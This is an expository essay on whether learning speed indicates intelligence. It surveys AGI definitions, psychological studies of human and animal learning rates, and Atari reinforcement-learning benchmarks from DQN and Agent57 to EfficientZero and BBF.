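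*Measuring universal intelligence* also describes a test that takes time into account. The tester can stop it at any moment, and the estimate improves the longer it runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random play averages 0. The agent starts with a very simple environment that lasts one microsecond, and each new environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the last. Complexity rises when the agent gains reward and falls when it loses reward, and no environment is repeated. The score is the average reward across all environments.

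Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters more in shorter tests. They measure speed by elapsed time, though a faster agent also gets to try more actions in each environment. With the suggested starting values, a test of a little over six minutes includes 47 environments, and the first 35 last less than a second each. A person who needs a second to react can expect to score zero on those 35, so their average cannot exceed about 0.26, even with perfect scores on the other 12. A program that reacts within microseconds could in principle get close to 1. Because the time slots keep growing, even a year-long test would include only about 75 environments, and the person's average still could not exceed 0.53. A tester who knows roughly how fast the agent is can start with a longer slot, but then has to decide how much speed should count.

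*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes a test in which an agent plays unfamiliar games with a fixed time budget and chooses for itself when to stop practising and start being scored.

### Performance in definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a broad range of mental tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize calls the similar idea of automating most such work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more data. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention learning, but a lot of paid work requires it. A newly hired accountant has to learn the firm's software and its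 clients' habits, and a system that couldn't do so would fail at the job. The definition sets no time limit for this learning, so employers would decide how long is acceptable.

Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. They rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging", one level below Competent. Their first principle is to look at capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. They still make the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, so learning counts as one more capability a system must have. They do not state how much experience a system may use to learn.

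Hendrycks and colleagues judge an AI by whether it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people, dividing cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for reasoning. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The nearest thing to a test of learning speed is "adaptation", one of five skills within reasoning, in which the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers. Speed is a separate ability that covers things like reading rates and reaction times.

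In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, including learning. They propose comparing a system with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting its percentile on each faculty separately. They say a system that falls below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses. So far this is a plan for testing. They name learning as one of the areas where good benchmarks are scarce.

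In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that AGI has already arrived. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across subjects and strong performance within each. They assess it through tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, much as people assess one another. The first tier includes passing a Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in written conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have ever made. They hold that the best language models meet the first two tiers, and that no one asks more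 than this of an individual human.

Critics of language models often complain that the models need far more text than any child hears. The closest Johnson comes to answering them is to say that speed and efficiency are possible outputs of general intelligence, not defining qualities of it. This is a claim about what "intelligence" means, and someone who agrees with Chollet would reject it. Tier-two evidence could not settle the disagreement, because an olympiad medal does not show how much practice came before it. Johnson also lists instant learning among the demands that exceed what people require of an individual human. That is fair, since no one learns instantly, but people do learn many things from a few examples, and asking a machine to match that is not asking for perfection.

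### A brilliant system that cannot learn

A system could do every existing job as well as a leading specialist but be unable to learn anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a similar case, an AI that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. They call this a form of "amnesia", admit that the total would be misleading, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, and attributes the problem to the score's equal weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the definition to require parity across the full profile, so a system with such a gap does not pass, whatever its total.

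Morris and colleagues would have to deny that the system is an AGI, since they make the ability to learn a prerequisite. OpenAI's charter would seem to count it as one, at least until the work changed. The system's universal intelligence depends on what "cannot learn" means. If it adapts during a task and forgets everything afterwards, it could score very well, because the formula starts it afresh in each environment and never tests memory between them. If it cannot adapt even during a task, it would do badly in most environments because they would be unfamiliar. Chollet's formula gives it zero on every job, whether or not it already knows the job.

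A score of zero poorly describes a system that could replace a surgeon tomorrow, and a regulator who relied on it would be making a serious mistake. Calling the system "general" is harder to defend, because its range is limited to the jobs that existed when its training stopped and shrinks as those jobs change. Its developers could retrain it every month and send out new copies, which might be good enough for most users. But then the company, its engineers and its computers would be doing the learning, and a tester would have to decide whether they count as part of the system.

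### A quick learner that stays a beginner

A system might learn any activity to the standard of a decent beginner within minutes and then never improve. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, it would stay at Emerging, the level of an unskilled person or slightly above. By the standard of Chen and his co-authors, it would have breadth without depth. In the five environments above, a learner that collected 30% of every payment from the start would score 0.30 in each and beat the explorer only in the first.

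Some measures of intelligence can give a high score to a system that never gets past beginner level at anything. Goertzel defines "intellectual breadth" by how evenly an agent's achievement per unit of resources is spread over different situations, so a system that was equally mediocre at everything could get the highest possible score. Under Chollet's definition, the result depends on the skill level the tester sets. A system that stops at beginner level may be the most intelligent in existence when tested at that level, but it scores zero at any higher level.

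Levelling off is also a failure to learn. After the first few minutes, this system gains no more from further experience than the brilliant system that cannot learn, and it performs much worse.

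## Learning speed as a sign of intelligence in people and animals

For about a century, psychologists have studied whether people who learn quickly also do well on intelligence tests. Others have compared how monkeys, pigeons, fish and bees learn.

### Intelligence as the capacity to learn

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which psychologists explained what they took intelligence to be. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Colvin considered it most helpful to treat intelligence as "equivalent to the capacity to learn". The tests of the day hardly measured learning directly, since many of their questions were about vocabulary, general information and arithmetic. Colvin argued that they worked anyway, provided everyone had had the same opportunity to learn the answers, because whoever knew more must then have learned more from the same experience. Such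 a test in effect measures performance after a fixed amount of experience, in this case a whole childhood.

Other contributors to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* did not define intelligence by learning. Thorndike called it "the power of good responses" and thought a test score was useful only to the extent that it predicted a person's performance on other intellectual tasks. Thurstone emphasized holding back an instinctive reaction, rethinking it in imagination and acting on the result.

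Colvin's phrase is also ambiguous, because a greater capacity to learn can mean mastering harder material or mastering the same material sooner. Colvin thought speed and efficiency of learning were correlated but "by no means perfectly", and he wanted tests on which slow, careful thinkers could show their ability.

### Thirty-nine days of practice

Woodrow (1938), in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice*, directly tested whether learning speed is a sign of intelligence. At the University of Illinois, 56 people practised seven tasks for 39 days and also took a set of intelligence tests. With practice, the average score rose from 47 to 86 for adding long numbers and from 34 to 51 for anagrams.

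Woodrow then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could account for the correlations among many scores. One factor matched what the intelligence tests measured, and those tests had loadings on it (correlations with the factor) of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The table shows the practice tasks' loadings on the same factor.

| Practice task | First days | Last days | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
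| Adding long numbers | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Replacing letters with digits | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Copying dot patterns from memory | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Crossing out vowels by a set of rules | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Estimating lengths | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Drawing "gates" of five lines at speed | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Anagrams | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Because his study had only 56 people, Woodrow treated loadings below about 0.26 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, only the gain in crossing out vowels was related to intelligence. He also found no general factor of improvement, so someone who gained a lot at adding was not especially likely to gain a lot at the other tasks. A few pairs of tasks shared a factor in their gains, and Woodrow expected practice on one task in a pair to help with the other.

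The result is evidence against a general ability to improve, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence than it first appears. Performance on most of the tasks had little to do with intelligence even on the first days, so improvement may not have either. A sample of 56 people can also easily miss a modest correlation. The gain over 39 days measures how much a person improved, but not whether they improved in the first week or the last.

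### The trouble with gain scores

A gain score is the final score minus the first one, so it includes the measurement errors of both. Someone who has a bad first day seems to improve more than they did. People with high first scores can look like slow learners when their scores are only returning to their usual level after a lucky first day.

If the two tests have the same reliability r (the share of the variation in scores that is not error) and the scores are equally spread out on both, the reliability of the gain is

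(r − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the correlation between first and final scores. Two good tests with r = 0.9 and c = 0.8 produce a gain with a reliability of only 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 between learning and intelligence would then appear as about 0.35, even if the intelligence test were perfect. Reliable tests reduce the problem. Woodrow averaged several days' scores at each end and got an average reliability of 0.94. If c had been 0.7, his gains would have had a reliability of 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as 0.45. So measurement error cannot explain loadings close to zero.

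Even with careful testing, the choice of scale can determine who learned more. Suppose one pupil goes from 50% to 60% correct and another from 90% to 97%. The first gained more percentage points, 10 against 7, but cut their errors by 20%, while the second cut theirs by 70%. The second also gained more in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), 1.28 against 0.41. Woodrow made the same point about going from 40 to 45 units of work and from 90 to 95, and expected that a scale with equal steps of ability would considerably change his conclusions about gains.

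### Do students differ in how fast they learn?

Researchers can now avoid subtracting two scores by fitting a curve to every attempt a student makes. In 2023 Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues did this with 27 sets of records from tutoring software, online courses and educational games. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, set out the model and the findings. The records held 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, from primary school to college. In simplified form, the model is

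log odds of a right answer = start + rate × number of earlier attempts

Initial performance and learning rate each depend partly on the student and partly on the skill. The typical student got 65% right on the first attempt and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%.

Koedinger and his colleagues found that students differed greatly in starting knowledge but much less in learning rate. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Students at the same percentiles of learning rate needed eight and seven attempts. The researchers called this similarity in rate an "astonishing regularity" and concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in preparation, not in how efficiently students learn.

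If they are right, learning speed is nearly useless for telling students apart. But the gap between the quartiles, 0.018 log odds per attempt, is small only in absolute terms. It is about a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09, and it adds up slowly over a long course of practice. A student who starts at the 25th percentile but learns at the faster rate would need about 46 attempts to catch one who starts at the 75th percentile and learns at the slower rate. In 21 of the 26 datasets that Lee and colleagues obtained, the median student had fewer than ten attempts at a skill.

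The finding has held up in new data. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, fitted the model to more than 15,000 students working on six mathematics topics with MATHia, a program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The gap in learning rate between the quartiles ranged from about 4% to 26% of the average, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course. Students with weaker mathematics preparation knew less at the start but learned at nearly the same rate as the others.

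Lee and colleagues reproduced these numbers, then changed which attempts the model used. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rate rose in 18 of the 20 datasets they could test, by a median of 118%. In all nine datasets where they compared short runs of practice (ten attempts or fewer) with longer ones, the spread in learning rate was larger in the short runs. In the short runs of one high-school geometry dataset, a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate learned about three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. In the long runs, the ratio was only 1.4.

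One likely reason is that learning curves flatten. A straight line fitted to a hundred attempts mostly describes the flat part, where everybody's rate is close to zero, and long runs dominate the data. In one dataset, only 16% of runs were longer than ten attempts, but they made up 80% of the observations. Another likely reason is that tutoring programs often move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave little data. Lee and colleagues do not say how much each of these matters. The figures for short runs may themselves be too high, because a run that stops as soon as a student gets a few right answers will tend to look steep. Simpson and colleagues expect larger differences in parts of MATHia where every student gets the same number of attempts.

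Justin Skycak raises a different objection in the blog post *Critique of Paper*, pointing out that the model starts counting at the first practice question. A student who grasps most of a lesson before that question can have the same learning rate afterwards as a student who grasps little of it. The model would attribute the quick student's advantage to starting knowledge. This objection is serious because nearly all the difference between students was in starting knowledge.

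It also brings back Colvin's assumption that students have had equal opportunities. If they have, those who start ahead learned faster at some earlier point. If they have not, those who start ahead may only have had better schools or more help. Practice records alone cannot separate these explanations. They also contain no intelligence scores, so they do not show whether the students who learn somewhat faster would score higher on an intelligence test. The regularity may also depend on good teaching. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Paulo Carvalho, one of Koedinger's co-authors, says the software created favourable conditions, with active practice and immediate feedback. Students left to work from a textbook could differ more.

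### Fast learners among the bees

*Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* found that most of the bee species it tested could learn to link a colour with a reward, including solitary species that nobody had used in such experiments before. Species with larger brains were more likely to learn. In *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, 18 bees from one colony first learned that yellow flowers were the most rewarding and then that blue ones were. Bees that learned the first rule quickly tended to learn the second quickly too, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But the two tasks were almost the same, so this is little evidence of how those bees would do at other tasks.

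Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, tested 85 bumblebees on a colour task and then tracked the food each one collected outside the laboratory over its lifetime. Fast and slow learners gathered food at similar rates, but the fast learners collected less in total. The colour task resembled foraging, so it should have predicted foraging success fairly well if any single task did.

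Two learners can also do equally well on a task without learning the same thing. *Structuring the World* describes an experiment by Avarguès-Weber and colleagues in which honeybees, human adults and infants saw displays of shapes that followed hidden regularities. The bees applied what they had learned to new displays as successfully as people did. The bees learned how often each shape appeared, and then how pairs of shapes were arranged, but never how reliably one shape predicted another. Adults and infants learned the most reliable groupings first. Counting the trials each learner needed to reach a set score would not have shown this difference.

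### Macphail's challenge

The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarises his view that "contextual variables" explain why one species does better than another on a test. These include eyesight, the movements the apparatus requires, hunger and how much the animal wants the reward. He set humans apart because only they have language.

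The history of one test supports him. An experimenter shows an animal a sample image and two others, and rewards it for choosing the one that matches. Animals can learn the right answers by rote, so experimenters also test them with images they have never seen. Chimpanzees and monkeys passed, and pigeons mostly failed. Colombo and Scarf (2020) explain in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* that the pigeons had been treating the three images as a single picture. Researchers then made them peck the sample 20 times before the other two images appeared, and trained them with three images instead of two. Three images can be laid out in 12 ways rather than four, which makes rote learning harder. After these changes, the pigeons did as well as monkeys on new images. Pigeons and monkeys also failed in the same way when both test images were new shapes.

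Macphail's argument is hard to refute because someone can always suggest another contextual variable, and Macphail admitted that no finite list of them exists. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, thinks it may be impossible to prove Macphail wrong, though he finds that many supposed differences in kind are differences of degree. Others think the evidence already goes against Macphail. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do vary in intelligence. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a task in which the animal has to sort images by one feature and ignore the rest. Primates, but not pigeons, learn it faster than comparable tasks where selective attention doesn't help.

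Colombo and Scarf see no differences in kind among nonhuman vertebrates, but think some species need more help from the experimenter than others before an ability appears. Monkeys could match new images after touching the sample once, while pigeons had to peck it 20 times. On this view, a monkey is more general than a pigeon because it succeeds under a wider range of conditions. Comparing those ranges is more useful than comparing how many trials each species needed under one set of conditions, which might suit one of them better.

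### Learning to learn

Harry Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys in the 1940s measured how much faster an animal learns after it has learned other things. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews them. A monkey chooses between two objects, one of which hides food. The same object stays correct for a few trials, and then the experimenter brings out a new pair. The monkey can only guess on the first trial with each pair, but the result shows which object is correct, so a monkey that fully understood the procedure would choose correctly from the second trial on.

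Harlow gave his monkeys 344 of these problems. On the first eight, they were right on 52% of second trials, barely better than chance. On the last 112, they were right on more than 90%. Harlow called this a learning set. Experience with earlier problems could not raise the monkeys' score on the first trial of a new one, but it made them learn faster. Growing used to the apparatus doesn't explain the improvement, because the monkeys had practised with it beforehand. Knowledge of the objects doesn't explain it either, because no feature marked the right answer from one problem to the next.

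Training on varied problems seems to help animals learn new ones. In one experiment Medin describes, monkeys that had 2,000 trials on the same six problems did no better afterwards than monkeys without that training. In another, monkeys given ten new problems a day did better later than monkeys given three new problems and seven repeats. But monkeys that worked through every pairing of just four objects also learned new problems well, as did chimpanzees trained on a single pair in which the correct object kept changing. In both cases the animals could not rely on one object always being right, which may matter more than the number of objects.

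Improvement across problems can also distinguish animals that perform alike on a single problem. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, tested monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn the first problem stopped improving at about 150 days. But learning sets were below the adult level at every age tested, and the youngest monkeys hardly formed them at all. A five-month-old monkey tested only on its first problem would therefore seem to have reached its full ability.

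This makes improvement across varied tasks a better sign of general intelligence than speed on any one task. It also partly answers Macphail. An animal's eyesight and interest in the reward will be about the same on problem 300 as on problem 1, so neither can easily explain why it now learns faster. Poor eyesight or low interest can still explain why an animal fails to improve, however. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman found in the 1960s that fish did not get better at tasks in which the rewarded choice keeps switching, but he acknowledged that the test conditions might be the cause.

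Learning to learn may not require much insight either. Medin thinks that monkeys carry over what they have learned about reward from one problem to similar ones, without needing complex abstraction. Harlow's problems varied only in the objects. Learning sets did carry over to other kinds of problem, but only partly. Monkeys that had done 168 problems with colours still started at chance on problems with shapes, though they then improved faster than they had with colours. A test meant to show general intelligence would need to vary the tasks much more than Harlow did. Testers would also need to record the subjects' earlier training, because someone who saw only the last of Harlow's problems would conclude that the monkeys could learn in a single trial.

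## The Atari benchmark, from final score to a two-hour budget

AI researchers found a more varied set of tasks than Harlow's in the games for the Atari 2600, a console released in 1977. It has more than 500 games, including shooters, puzzles and sports. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play them. The program receives the screen image and selects one of 18 joystick actions, and any change in the game's score serves as the reward. Every game therefore becomes a reinforcement-learning task with the same inputs and outputs.

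Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test for "general competency", meaning competence at many tasks without special preparation for each. Atari games suited this purpose because they are varied and because game companies designed them with no AI method in mind. The team tuned five sets of visual features for a simple learning program on five games, then tested them on 50 others chosen largely at random. One set that did reasonably well on the first five games did much worse on the new ones. Testing on unseen games guards against the kind of preparation Chollet objects to, but less so when researchers use the same games year after year, as they have.

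The test measured final performance. A program practised each game for 5,000 rounds of up to five minutes, or as much as 17 days of play. It then played 500 more rounds with learning switched off, and the test recorded its average score in those rounds.

The console draws 60 frames a second, but most programs don't choose a new action for every frame. Bellemare and colleagues had theirs hold each action for five frames. Four later became the standard, which gives 15 decisions a second. Researchers count experience in either frames or decisions (also called steps or interactions), so at the standard rate, 100,000 decisions is the same amount of play as 400,000 frames.

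### A scale from random play to a human tester

Ten points are worth a lot in Boxing and almost nothing in Alien. The human-normalised score puts all the games on one scale, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100% × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The human score comes from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores. In Boxing, random play gets 0.1 points and the tester got 12.1. DreamerV3, a program from 2023 that practises inside its own simulation of the game, gets 82 after about two hours of real play, according to *NASDAQ* (2026). Its human-normalised score is (82 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1), or 683%. In Alien, random play gets 227.8, the tester got 7,127.7 and DreamerV3 gets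 1,118, for a human-normalised score of 13%.

The choice of average matters a great deal when scores are this uneven. DreamerV3's scores on the first nine games in the same set, in alphabetical order, are: Alien 13%, Amidar 5%, Assault 89%, Asterix 10%, Bank Heist 52%, Battle Zone 52%, Boxing 683%, Breakout 29% and Chopper Command 21%. The mean is 106%, which sounds superhuman, although DreamerV3 beat the tester only at Boxing. The median is 29%. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which *JEDI* (2026) defines as the mean of the middle half of the scores from all games and runs. With one score per game, dropping the top two and bottom two of these nine gives an interquartile mean of 33%.

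The human end of the scale also depends on which player is chosen. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner, who averaged 156 points at Seaquest, while the professional tester scored 42,055.

### Final scores: DQN and Agent57

DQN made the benchmark famous in 2015. It uses a neural network that takes the latest screens as input and estimates, for each possible action, how much reward will follow if DQN takes that action and plays well afterwards. DQN usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, to keep exploring. To learn, it compares each estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the best action on the next screen, then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. It also stores its past moves and keeps learning from samples of them. Google Research reports that switching off this replay made DQN much worse.

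DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions. That is about 38 days of continuous play, almost 500 times as long as the tester practiced. It matched or beat the tester at 29 of its 49 games. The design and settings were the same for every game, but training started from scratch each time and produced a separate agent for each game, so any generality DQN had was in its learning method.

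Later programs raised the averages much further but still failed completely at a few games. MuZero scored 27,469% at Beam Rider but did no better than random play at Venture. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends capping each game's score at 100%. MuZero's mean over 57 games was 5,662% uncapped and 90% capped.

Agent57, from DeepMind, was the first program of its kind to beat the tester at all 57 games, so its capped score was 100%. It learns 32 styles of play at once, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking. The exploratory styles earn an extra, artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. A controller tracks which styles have scored well recently and uses them more.

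Agent57 passed the tester at 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play spread across many copies running at the same time. A skier loses five seconds for each missed gate, but the whole reward comes at the end of the run, so the program has to connect a mistake with a much later penalty. Reinforcement-learning programs usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per decision. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 0.004% of its value, while with 0.9999 it keeps 90%. Agent57 needed the higher factor for Skiing, which also made its estimates noisier and so required more data.

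A human-normalised score of 100% also means different things in different games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337, and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play has a human-normalised score of only 108%. In Beam Rider, scores above 27,000% are possible.

Agent57's results are peak scores. The team averaged the learning curves from several runs and reported the highest point, which is at least as high as the score when training stopped. Even so, beating one reference player at every game is good evidence that the learning method is general across Atari games, though it needed more experience than any person could get.

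### What Frostbite showed about DQN

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three co-authors argued that DQN and people may be learning different things. In Frostbite, their main example, the original DQN was still below 10% of the tester's level after 924 hours of play. After about five minutes of practice, the two co-authors who tried the game were nearing the tester's average, with 3,520 and 4,060 points. Each played only one session and knew what point they hoped to make, so the exact scores mean little, but that bias could hardly explain a gap of several hundred hours.

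"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also argues that DQN depends heavily on how a game awards points. Frostbite gives the player points for reaching each active ice floe, which rewards a program for steps towards building the igloo. Without those points, DQN would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it got any reward. A person can work out that the igloo is the goal without getting points for each piece.

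A person who has learned Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a few points. DQN would need substantial retraining for each of these goals, and changing the colours of the objects would ruin its play. A benchmark that limits practice time does not test this kind of flexibility, because a program could learn Frostbite in ten minutes and still fail when the colours change.

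One reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and his co-authors agreed, and replied that machines should learn to use prior knowledge as people do.

### Two hours of play per game

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) limited programs to about 100,000 decisions per game, and this limit became the Atari 100k benchmark. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. DQN had 500 times as much. The tester practiced for about as long as the benchmark allows, so a score of 100% means that the program played about as well as the tester did after a similar amount of play.

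Atari 100k scores programs at a single early point on their learning curves, so one that scores poorly may still outperform the others after longer training, as IQN did in Korkmaz's experiments.

The benchmark has 26 games instead of 57. Kaiser and colleagues kept the games in which their own program or Rainbow, an improved DQN, did better than random play within the budget. That makes sense for comparing methods, because a game where every method scores zero can't separate them. But it leaves out some of the hardest games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, so 100% on Atari 100k is much weaker evidence of generality than Agent57's 100% on all 57.

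### Practising in a learned simulator

Kaiser and colleagues suspected that people learn quickly partly because they can predict what will happen next in a game. Their program, SimPLe, learns to make such predictions and then practises on them:

1. It plays the real game at random and records what happens.
2. It trains a network to predict the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and the chosen action. This network is now a rough simulator, or "world model", of the game.
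3. It practises inside the simulator. Prediction errors build up over time, so it restarts from a real recorded situation about every 50 decisions.
4. It plays the real game again for 6,400 decisions with its improved policy, adds the recordings to its data and goes back to step 2.

SimPLe repeats this loop 15 times. Including the random play at the start, it makes 102,400 decisions in the real game, slightly over the nominal budget, and 15.2 million in the simulator.

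SimPLe did better than random play at every game except Bank Heist. On more than half the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to reach the same score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. But Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for runs ten times as long as these. Other researchers showed that it could do much better in short runs with different settings, and each method then won 13 of the 26 games. Much of SimPLe's early advantage therefore existed because hardly anyone had tried to make the older methods work with so little data.

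SimPLe learned faster than PPO, a standard method without a simulator, but its lead had disappeared by 500,000 decisions. When SimPLe's policy was trained further with PPO, it started ahead of PPO trained from scratch but finished at a lower level. Kaiser and colleagues think this was probably because the policy had already settled on a few actions and no longer explored enough. Training that gets the most out of 100,000 decisions can therefore limit how much a program improves with further training.

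SimPLe was still weak by human standards, with a median of 14%. Later programs mostly stopped predicting every pixel. DreamerV3 and several others compress each screen into a short internal code, predict how the code will change, and practise on the predicted codes. DreamerV3's interquartile mean is 54%, according to *NASDAQ*.

### Searching before each move

A learned model can also help a program choose its next move. MuZero uses its model to try out sequences of actions before each decision, exploring the promising ones more. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, and the network then trains to imitate them. But MuZero does poorly when it has only 100,000 decisions to learn from.

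Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) changed MuZero in three ways to make EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, estimates of future reward and the moves its search preferred, which provide very little information in a game where points are rare. One change in EfficientZero is to also train the model so that the state it predicts matches the network's encoding of the actual next screen, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

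EfficientZero's next change is to predict the total reward over the next several steps, so the exact timing of a reward matters less. MuZero predicts the reward for each step, and its errors add up as it predicts further ahead. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.

Finally, the stored games come from earlier, weaker versions of the program, so the rewards that followed a move may underestimate what the program could now earn. EfficientZero uses its current model to recompute part of the estimate.

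EfficientZero's mean human-normalized score was 194% and its median 109%, according to the paper's abstract (the results section gives 190% and 116%). Ye and colleagues give DQN's scores after 200 million frames as 220% and 96%. EfficientZero thus had a higher median and a slightly lower mean after 1/500 as much play. It was the first program to exceed the human reference on the benchmark's usual averages. But about half of its game scores were at or below 109%, some far below.

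*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

### Learning more from each frame

A program with no simulator can also learn more from its two hours by training on its recorded play more often. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates a program makes per decision in the game. DQN makes one update every four decisions, a ratio of 0.25. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that the small budget forces programs to reuse their data, which leads to high replay ratios. A version of Rainbow tuned for short runs uses a ratio of 1, and its successor SPR uses 2.

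Raising the ratio alone does not work for long, because networks tend to overfit to their early experience. They learn the details of the first few hundred rounds too well and then have trouble learning anything new. One crude remedy is to reset part of the network to random values from time to time. The program loses some of what it has learned but keeps its recordings, so it can quickly relearn from a larger collection than it had before.

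*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) combined these ideas in a program called BBF. With a replay ratio of 8, BBF makes 800,000 updates in a full run, instead of the 25,000 it would make at DQN's ratio. If each update sampled as many frames as DQN's, BBF would replay each frame about 256 times, compared with eight for DQN. Every 40,000 updates, BBF resets the final layers of its network and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values.

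BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's, with 15 layers of image processing instead of three, each four times the design's standard width. Larger networks usually did worse with so little data. SR-SPR, the program BBF builds on, stopped improving at one or two times the standard width, while BBF kept improving up to four times. Stronger resets and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers small, improved BBF's results.

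BBF also addresses the trade-off between learning speed and final performance. When a program updates its estimate of an action's value, it can count the real rewards from the next n decisions and use its own estimate for the rest. Theory predicts that a larger n speeds up learning but leaves a larger final error. BBF starts with n = 10 after each reset and reduces it to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, so it learns quickly at first and more accurately later. This worked better than keeping n at 3 or 10.

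BBF's interquartile mean was above 100%, about twice SR-SPR's and similar to EfficientZero's. It was the first program to reach human level on this measure without a learned simulator or search. A run takes about six hours on one graphics processor, so BBF spends more time training on recorded play than playing. It is as efficient as a person only if efficiency is measured in frames of play.

### All 57 games in fewer frames

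Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, argued that a limit of 100,000 decisions was too tight because it encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy and probably prevents any meaningful learning in the hard ones. It isn't clear that a program starting from scratch could solve some games at all with so little data. The researchers preferred to fix the target, beating the tester at all 57 games, and measure how many frames a program needed to reach it. A fixed threshold, unlike a fixed budget, keeps the hard games in the test, but each experiment takes much more computation.

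Their program, MEME, is a more efficient version of Agent57. Agent57 uses each recording of its play to train only the style that produced it, while MEME trains all 32 styles on every recording and replays recordings more often. Learning this intensively can make a program's estimates of future score diverge, so MEME skips an update when an estimate has moved far from its older value and the update would push it further away. Relying on an older copy of the network for stability instead of this safeguard hurt performance more than any other change they tested.

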